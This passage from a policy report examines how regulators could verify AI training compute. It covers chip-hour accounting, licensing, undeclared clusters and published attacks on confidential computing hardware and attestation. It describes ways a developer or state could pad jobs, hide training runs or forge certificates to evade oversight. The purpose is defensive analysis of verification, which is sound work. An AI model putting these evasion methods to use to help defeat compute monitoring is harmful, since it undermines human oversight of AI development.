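So far the example takes the 640,000 hours at face value. A developer could also inflate the hours of a declared job and do something else with the difference, so the Verifier has to judge how long that job should have taken. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this:

`chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)`

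Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Baker and colleagues put it at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software quality. If the developer says its job ran at 40% utilisation and the Verifier believes 50% was possible, the same work should have taken 512,000 hours rather than 640,000. The difference of 128,000 hours is more than twice the gap the Verifier was investigating.

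If the Verifier assumes high utilisation, cheating becomes harder, but the Verifier will wrongly suspect honest developers whose code is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help them improve their software, perhaps with compensation. The Verifier should also base its estimate on the chips' speed in confidential mode. If it used the unprotected speed, a 13% slowdown would leave an honest developer with about 74,000 of its 640,000 hours unexplained.

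To save memory, training programs often discard activations during the forward pass and recompute them to calculate the gradients. The forward pass takes about two of the usual six operations per parameter per token, so repeating all of it raises the total to eight. A Verifier that counts the operations the hardware performed will then get a figure a third higher than one that counts only the operations the model required, and a developer could use the discrepancy to hide other work.

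A Prover can also pad a job. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it, each with a possible defence:

- It can claim to have run the same job more often than it did. The Verifier can look for near-duplicates and require them to be rare.
- It can declare code with useless calculations that the chips never carried out. The Verifier would have to find them by inspecting the code, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest of the three.
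- It can declare inference whose outputs it can predict without running the full model. The Verifier can ask for the model's intermediate activations and try to reproduce them.

The chip's rated performance may also be false if its maker is helping the Prover. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or taking a few apart. A Prover could also run chips above their rated speed to get more work out of each declared hour. Counting clock cycles would reveal this better than counting hours, and O'Gara and colleagues report that clock cycles are a good single measure for licences.

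If the chips' own reports of their hours can't be trusted, a verifier could use sensors to measure electricity use and estimate the work from that. But the number of operations per unit of energy varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moved and the temperature. Confidential mode also changes this ratio. In one inference test on software that was not tuned for confidential mode, a B200 drew 687 watts without protection and 543 watts with it, because the protected chip spent more time waiting. Estimates calibrated on unprotected jobs could therefore be wrong for protected ones.

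Alternatively, the Verifier could check whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared job. Baker and colleagues note that a Prover might be able to do the job in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern. Nobody has established how hard that would be.

Accounting is better at ruling out a large hidden run than a small one. A Verifier that can estimate the hours of declared jobs only to within 10% can't exclude a hidden job that used 5% of the cluster.

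### Offline licensing

Counters and accounts reveal a missing certificate after the hidden job has run. Offline licensing makes chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Baker and colleagues propose a version in which chips periodically share their certificates and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time.

O'Gara and colleagues break such a system into three components. A licence is a signed message that permits a certain amount of work. A meter on the chip measures how much of that work the chip has done, and a throttling mechanism limits the chip when the licence runs out. The licence names one device, so the owner can't use it on others, and carries a number that must be higher than the previous licence's, so the owner can't use it twice. A clock on the chip could make licences expire, so the owner couldn't save them up for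 one large undeclared run.

If each chip's licence in the example cluster allowed 24 hours of work, and the regulator renewed it only after receiving certificates for the previous 24 hours, the developer could hide at most 24,576 GPU-hours before the chips stopped. An hourly licence would cut that to 1,024 GPU-hours. But the regulator would then have to issue 1,024 licences every hour, and a fault in its system could halt an honest developer's training run.

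A licence shows only that somebody allowed the chip to run. The regulator still depends on the certificates to learn what the chip did, so a developer that could declare a forbidden job as a harmless one would get its licences renewed.

O'Gara and colleagues cite a smaller-scale commercial version, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences for certain features of their processors. Using licences to enforce a treaty would be far more contentious, because whoever issues them could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which a few of the Prover's own chips approve the licences. The Verifier would monitor all communication with those chips but could not refuse a request.

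### Chips that nobody declared

Every total in the accounting example is based on 1,024 GPUs. If the developer has another 1,024 in a building that the regulator doesn't know about, the regulator's count of available hours will leave those GPUs out, and the regulator won't know to ask for their certificates. The accounts for the known cluster could still balance.

Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task. A hidden cluster could occupy part of a known data centre or a site of its own, or consist of many small groups of chips in different places. Finding them depends on other sources, such as chip production records, inspections, satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A Prover will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected. If the Verifier has a 99% chance of catching an undeclared run on known chips but only a 30% chance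 of finding a hidden data centre, its overall chance of catching a Prover who cheats is closer to 30%.

Small amounts of undeclared computing in known and secret clusters can also add up to a violation. If an agreement forbids more than 100,000 undeclared GPU-hours per month, a developer that hid 60,416 hours in its known cluster and 60,000 in a secret one would break the rule while staying under the limit in each. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at about half the overall limit.

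Even if every cluster is declared, a developer could split one training run among several data centres or cloud companies so that each handles only a modest job, as O'Gara and colleagues warn. To detect this, the regulator would have to collect the certificates in one place and link them by their input and output hashes. Methods for training across distant sites are improving, which makes a "cluster" harder to define.

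Licensing is the only one of the four methods that would also restrict a hidden data centre, because its chips would stop working without new licences. It works only on chips that have the licensing mechanism, whether built in or added later. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without it, and each year of delay adds to the stock that a developer could use in secret.

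## Whether the machine's owner or the chip's maker can defeat the check

Counters, licences and certificates all depend on chips that measure accurately and sign only what they measured. A developer under inspection may own those chips, choose the software that starts them and control access to the building. The company that designed the chips could also favour either the developer or the government inspecting it.

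### Leaked data and leaked keys

Anyone who holds the attestation key can forge reports. A developer with that key could enter any measurements, add the regulator's nonce and sign the report on an ordinary computer, and the report would pass all the Verifier's checks. A leak of training data, by contrast, harms the data's owner but leaves the regulator's evidence intact.

Guo, Paverd and colleagues conclude in *VerifiableFL* that enclaves are a poor basis for claims about training, because an enclave's reports can be trusted only as far as the enclave can keep secrets. They also note that anyone who obtains a key protecting a connection to an enclave can pose as the enclave for as long as the connection lasts.

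| What leaks | What the data's owner loses | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or weights | Their secrecy | Nothing |
| The key to an encrypted connection | The secrecy of what passes over it | Confidence that the messages came from the enclave |
| The attestation key | Nothing directly | Any reason to believe reports from that chip |

Intel keeps its attestation key in the Quoting Enclave, and Guo and colleagues point out that this enclave's memory can leak like any other enclave's. AMD keeps its key in the Secure Processor, which never exposes it to software.

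A developer that owns the machine would try to obtain the attestation key, or to alter the job inside the enclave without invalidating the report. It would have no need to steal the data, which is already its own.

### Known weaknesses, by the access they need

On a rented server, the attacker may be another customer whose only access is running programs on the same processor. Such programs can sometimes learn about an enclave through a side channel, an unintended leak of information through traces such as timing, memory access or power use. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places one group of these leaks outside the company's threat model, the set of attacks the product was designed to resist. AMD leaves the defence to programmers, who can write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

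Whoever controls the hypervisor can observe more. *SNPeek*, a research toolkit, measures side-channel leaks from AMD's confidential virtual machines, and *TDXRay* traces the memory accesses of Intel's. In its bulletin on *SNPeek*, AMD calls the leaks known and out of scope, though it has added some protections to its Zen 5 processors. AMD takes the same position in its *TDXRay* bulletin and reports no new vulnerability in its products. In the example job, the tokenizer looks up different entries for different text, so its memory accesses might reveal something about the training data. That could worry a developer using rented servers, but it would not help the developer deceive a regulator.

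Someone who controls the host can also threaten the integrity of a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that a flaw disclosed in January 2026 let a hostile host run its own code inside confidential virtual machines on AMD Zen 1–5 processors. AMD had already issued microcode updates in July and October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a flaw disclosed in April 2026 let a hostile host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. AMD responded with firmware updates. AMD (2026) lists another flaw, in its SEV firmware, that could let a malicious hypervisor undermine a guest's integrity.

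Fabricked needed no physical access, and the researchers reported that it worked every time. AMD keeps the attestation key away from software, but this did not prevent the forgery because the attack defeated the isolation around the virtual machine. A Verifier therefore needs the chip both to keep its key secret and to describe the virtual machine correctly.

AMD rated StackWarp as medium severity, with a score of 4.6 out of 10. Severity scores are lower for attacks that require administrator privileges. That is sensible for a cloud customer who trusts most administrators, but a developer inspected on its own servers always has those privileges. A regulator should therefore take such a "medium" flaw seriously.

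Physical access gives an attacker still more options, and researchers have published four such attacks since September 2025:

- Battering RAM, disclosed on 30 September 2025, put the confidentiality and integrity of AMD SEV-SNP guests at risk, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation.
- WireTap, from the same period, captured valuable data on servers with the older DDR4 type of memory, and SecurityWeek reports that the chip makers considered it out of scope.
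- TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP systems with newer DDR5 memory, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a mitigation.
- DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, affected Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP and allowed forged attestation on TDX, but both companies again called physical attacks out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

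AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), confirms the loss of confidentiality. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because the GPU's evidence relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. A Verifier therefore cannot fall back on the GPU's report when the CPU's protection has failed.

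An attacker who controls the network path may be able to redirect a connection so that a client checks a genuine server and then unknowingly sends its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes this weakness, CVE-2026-33697, which was reported in July 2026 and affected systems including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. An IETF working group is adding formal verification to its standards work.

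A diverted connection is most dangerous when the Verifier sends something secret, such as a decryption key or the questions for a hidden safety test. A regulator that only reads a finished workload certificate faces less risk, but it still needs to know which machine signed the certificate.

### What the makers exclude

Intel and AMD acknowledged these physical attacks but did not treat them as failures of their products. That position is defensible for cloud customers, because the provider guards its buildings and could lose business if its staff tampered with servers. The customer can therefore rely on the provider for physical security and on the chip for the rest.

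A regulator checking a developer's own data centre can't divide the job this way, because the developer employs the guards. The industry's aim of making such attacks uneconomic does not help much either. The equipment for DDRop costs under $200, and the attacker needs only brief physical access and control of the server's software. Skilled labour would cost more, but a company that spends billions on data centres could easily afford it.

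After Battering RAM, Intel pointed to another memory-encryption feature in some of its Xeon processors and urged customers to physically protect their devices, SecurityWeek reported. This advice helps owners keep attackers out, but a Verifier can't rely on it when the owner is the attacker.

### RAND's judgement of on-chip security

Baker and colleagues concluded in their RAND working paper that checking jobs with features built into AI chips faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". They thought current and next-generation chips were unlikely to be robust, but said existing features might prove secure enough. The physical attacks of autumn 2025, which came after the paper, make their pessimism about these chips more plausible.

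Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. It also reported 21 hardware vulnerabilities that its own staff found that year. These counts are hard to interpret because some of the flaws may have been minor, and a company that searches harder will find more. But they do show that a Verifier should plan for new flaws during the life of any agreement.

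Security experts told Baker and colleagues that chip manufacturers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no programme for paying outsiders who report flaws (a bug bounty), and companies that had one seldom offered more than $100,000. A method of forging training certificates could be worth far more than that to a state.

Several interviewees recommended dedicating a part of the chip solely to security, because simpler hardware is easier to protect. Nvidia's GPUs use a processor that also handles other tasks. But one expert said that researchers had broken even the dedicated security modules, every one they had managed to obtain.

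The iPhone, however, offers some evidence that security protections can become harder to break. Breaking an iPhone's start-up protections was common in the early and mid-2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones with very old software. Apple has had years of attacks to learn from, and it controls both the phone's hardware and its software. AI chips could improve in the same way, but their makers face pressure to release faster chips quickly, and security features can slow both the chip and its release.

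### Updates and revoked keys

Firmware updates help against flaws that software can fix, and AMD released them for StackWarp and Fabricked. A Verifier can reject any report from a machine with older firmware, and it can also require particular settings. One of the StackWarp researchers advised operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, for virtual machines with high integrity requirements. AMD's attestation report shows whether hyperthreading is on.

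Installing an update doesn't make earlier evidence reliable. AMD issued its first StackWarp update in July 2025, so the owner of an affected server could have altered any job that ran before then without changing its launch measurement. A regulator that had accepted certificates from such servers would have to decide whether to still accept them. If the developer had saved its checkpoints, the regulator could rerun parts of the most important jobs, but otherwise it could only record that the certificates were in doubt.

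Some flaws have no software fix. The Battering RAM paper confirms that software and firmware updates cannot fix the flaw it describes, and SC Media reports that no simple software patch is feasible for DDRop. Baker and colleagues write that a chip's earliest start-up code is often permanent, so a mistake in it can last for the life of the chip.

Revoking a leaked key works only if someone learns of the leak. A developer that extracted a key from its own server would not disclose it, and the forged reports would look the same as genuine ones. The Verifier might notice only if other evidence contradicted the reports, for instance if the server's electricity meter showed no activity during the declared job.

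If a flaw affects every chip of one design, revocation becomes extremely expensive, because honest owners can no longer use their chips for verification either. Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100s, which would cost $120 billion to replace at $30,000 each. A government facing that cost would be tempted to keep accepting reports from the flawed chips.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

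The Verifier could instead make physical tampering visible. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it, whereas a tamper-proof one is meant to prevent the attack, for example by destroying the chip. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard and compares it with the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors do not have to make cheating impossible if they can reliably detect it.

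O'Gara and colleagues set a higher standard, and consider robust protection against tampering essential, possibly even against states. The right standard depends on how quickly inspectors would arrive and what they could then do. A broken seal found after three months is useful evidence against a company that a court can fine, but less useful against a state that has already finished training a forbidden model.

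Baker and colleagues suggest random inspections and tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's. Cameras are important because an attack may need only brief access to the server. If the developer removes its equipment before inspectors arrive, the server will look normal, but a seal or a recording can still show that someone opened it.

The chance of detection depends on how many servers the developer has to open. Suppose that a cluster has 128 servers and inspectors check the seals on five of them, chosen at random:

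| Servers that the developer opened | Chance that five inspections find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 13 | 42% |
| 64 | 97% |

These figures assume that no opened server has a convincing replacement seal. Staff may also open several servers a month for legitimate repairs. An inspector would have to attend each repair and fit a new seal, or review a recording of the repair.

Seals do nothing against an attack through the hypervisor, which leaves the case closed. The Verifier needs them together with current firmware.

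### Registering each machine

An ordinary attestation report shows that a genuine chip started certain software, but not where the chip is. SC Media traces the diverted connections to this gap. The Verifier can narrow the gap by keeping a register of machines. An inspector visits each server, records the identities and public keys of its chips, and seals the server. The Verifier then rejects reports from any chip not on the register, even if the chip has a valid certificate from its maker.

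Registration prevents a developer from using a compromised server elsewhere to produce evidence for the declared cluster. It also limits what a stolen key can do, because the key can sign reports only as the server it came from. If the Verifier requires a report from each server and does not rely on a list signed by the coordinating server, the developer would have to compromise all 128 servers to forge a job that runs on all of them. The inspections are good at detecting the opening of that many servers.

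Without inspections, the register would add little protection. If each server needed one device like DDRop's, the devices for the whole cluster would cost less than $25,600. The developer could also extract a key from a registered server and use it on another machine, and the register would not reveal this.

### Exclaves

Guo and colleagues propose removing most of the secrets an attacker could steal. Their design, the exclave, protects integrity but not confidentiality, so the host can read everything inside an exclave but should be unable to change it. The only secret is the attestation key, which stays in a separate security processor.

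VerifiableFL applies this idea to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. In each round, every organisation trains the model on its own data and sends an update to a coordinator, which combines the updates. A separate exclave carries out each task and produces a signed record containing hashes of the task's inputs, code and outputs.

An auditor then links the records by their input and output hashes, as with workload certificates. If an organisation promised to add privacy noise to its updates but skipped that task, its training output would lead directly to the combining task, and the auditor would see the missing step. If the organisation changed its dataset between rounds, the new hash would appear in the records.

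Across six small models, VerifiableFL reduced training speed by about 5% to 11% compared with unprotected training, while ordinary confidential virtual machines reduced it by 1% to 7%. The largest was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which four organisations trained on one H100 each. Filtering harmful text out of each organisation's dataset took 257 seconds, or 2% of the job. In a test with artificial records for 100 organisations and 1,000 rounds, the auditor needed 19 seconds to check the signatures and connect the records. The integrity checks cut disk read speed by 62%, so reading large datasets could be slower.

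A real exclave needs changes to AMD's firmware, which only AMD can make. Guo and colleagues therefore imitated one with a virtual TPM inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, which they acknowledge is slightly less secure. They also assume that nobody will physically extract the key from the security processor, because that takes so much money and expertise. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital in a research partnership, but not for a state.

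Exclaves suit a developer that owns its servers, but a developer that rents them would have to let the cloud company see its weights. More seriously, an exclave prevents forgery through leaks but not attacks that alter what happens inside the enclave, as several recent ones did. The proposed exclave relies on the same AMD memory isolation that Fabricked defeated, so it would probably have failed too.

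### Who vouches for the chip

Suppose that the owner never tampers with anything. The Verifier still has to trust the chip's maker, which has several ways to falsify the result:

| What the maker controls | What a dishonest maker could do | What the Verifier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for attestation keys | Certify a key that is not in any chip | Accept only keys from registered chips |
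| Signatures on firmware | Approve firmware that reports false measurements | Inspect the source code and take over approval |
| The online verification service | Give a false answer, or none | Check the reports itself |
| The chip's design | Add a hidden function | Review the design and scan a sample of chips |

A regulator that runs its own checking software doesn't have to rely on the maker's verification service, but it still depends on the maker's root key and reference values. SC Media reports that researchers and regulatory bodies such as the BSI, Germany's information security agency, question whether confidential computing can give Europe real digital sovereignty. Their doubt applies to any government that depends on another country's chips.

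Taking over firmware approval from the chip's maker is more ambitious. Baker and colleagues suggest that if neither the Verifier nor the Prover trusts the maker's reference values, the two create new ones together by simulating an approved start-up in a protected environment. They warn that malicious firmware might report a false measurement of itself. To rule this out, the Verifier may have to examine the memory that stores the chip's first start-up program.

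The danger depends on whose side the chip's maker is on. If China checked an American company that used Nvidia GPUs, it might fear that the United States could make Nvidia certify false reports. If the United States checked a Chinese company using the same GPUs, the Verifier would worry less about false reports, but China might fear a hidden function that copied its models or switched the chips off. Chips made in China would reverse the problem. Huawei has developed or announced its own form of confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues, and an American Verifier would have little reason to trust Huawei's keys.

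An open design could reassure both sides. Ansari mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two published root-of-trust designs that Petrie and colleagues recommend for a guarantee processor. The Verifier would also have to confirm that the published part controls the chip's security. Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy, with another part of the chip in control.

### Sampling and scanning chips

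To find out whether a chip matches its published design, the Verifier has to look inside it. Baker and colleagues describe a procedure based on methods that the semiconductor industry already uses to investigate faults and patent disputes:

1. The Verifier picks chips at random from those that the Prover uses.
2. A laboratory removes the layers of each chip one at a time and photographs them with an electron microscope.
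3. Software compares the images with the layout that the maker declared.
4. Engineers check that this layout implements the published design, and search the design itself for hidden functions.

The procedure destroys the chips. It could also be slow, because a modern chip may have up to 100 layers and features a few nanometres across. A laboratory could save time by exposing a different layer on each of many identical chips, or by scanning only the part that handles security. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open problem, so a treaty could not yet rely on step 4.

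Scanning works best against a backdoor in the design itself, because every chip would then contain it and a single thorough scan might be enough. It works much less well against a few altered chips among many normal ones. If 1% of a large stock were altered, the Verifier would have to scan 299 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Scanning destroys the chips, which at $30,000 each would cost about $9 million. If only 10 chips in a cluster of 100,000 were altered, the Verifier would have to destroy about 26,000 chips, worth roughly $780 million, for the same chance. Such small numbers are important because O'Gara and colleagues warn that a handful of compromised devices could connect two clusters.

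A scan also can't show whether the maker kept a copy of a chip's secret key. To check this, the Verifier would have to supervise how each chip gets its key, ideally by having the chip generate its own key after it leaves the factory. The maker would have to design the chip to allow this.

Chip makers may object to revealing their designs. Baker and colleagues reply that disclosure could gain a maker its customers' confidence, and that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip technology. The second argument is unlikely to reassure makers. A separate verification device, with a simpler design and a supplier that both sides accept, would avoid much of this dispute.

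### What each kind of Verifier can expect

| Situation | What a valid report is worth today | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer checks a cloud provider | Good evidence against other customers and most administrators, if the firmware is current; little against a provider that tampers with its own servers | A contract, outside audits of the building and prompt updates |
| A regulator checks a developer | Similar, if the developer rents from an independent cloud company; if it owns the servers, mainly evidence that it did not cheat carelessly | Registered and sealed servers, inspections, and reruns of part of the job |
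| A state checks another state | Little on its own | All of the above, plus scanned chips and checks on separate hardware |

A domestic regulator has an advantage over a foreign state. To forge certificates for a large cluster, a company would have to get employees to tamper with servers, and any of them might report it. A false certificate could also be evidence of deliberate fraud, since it might be harder to pass off as a mistake than a false sentence in a written declaration. Attestation can therefore deter cheating even where a determined owner could defeat it.

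Deterrence is weaker between states because the government under inspection may order the tampering and protect those who do it. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues expect that evading the technical checks will remain possible until researchers make substantial progress.

A public contest could settle much of the dispute over whether owners can defeat the check. The organisers would give several expert teams their own sealed and registered servers with current firmware, several months and a state-level budget. Each team would try to produce an acceptable certificate for a training job that never ran, without leaving signs that inspectors could find. If any team succeeded, governments would know not to rely on that generation of hardware alone. If all of them failed, the result would apply only to that generation and budget,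 so the organisers would have to repeat the contest for each new chip. The prize would also need to be well above the usual $100,000 bounty, or the best attackers might save their methods for a higher bidder.

The dispute about makers needs a different test, in which a laboratory receives the published design and a mix of normal chips and chips with hidden changes, and has to tell them apart. Until a laboratory can do this reliably, a state that distrusts the designer has no good reason to accept the chip's signature as proof.
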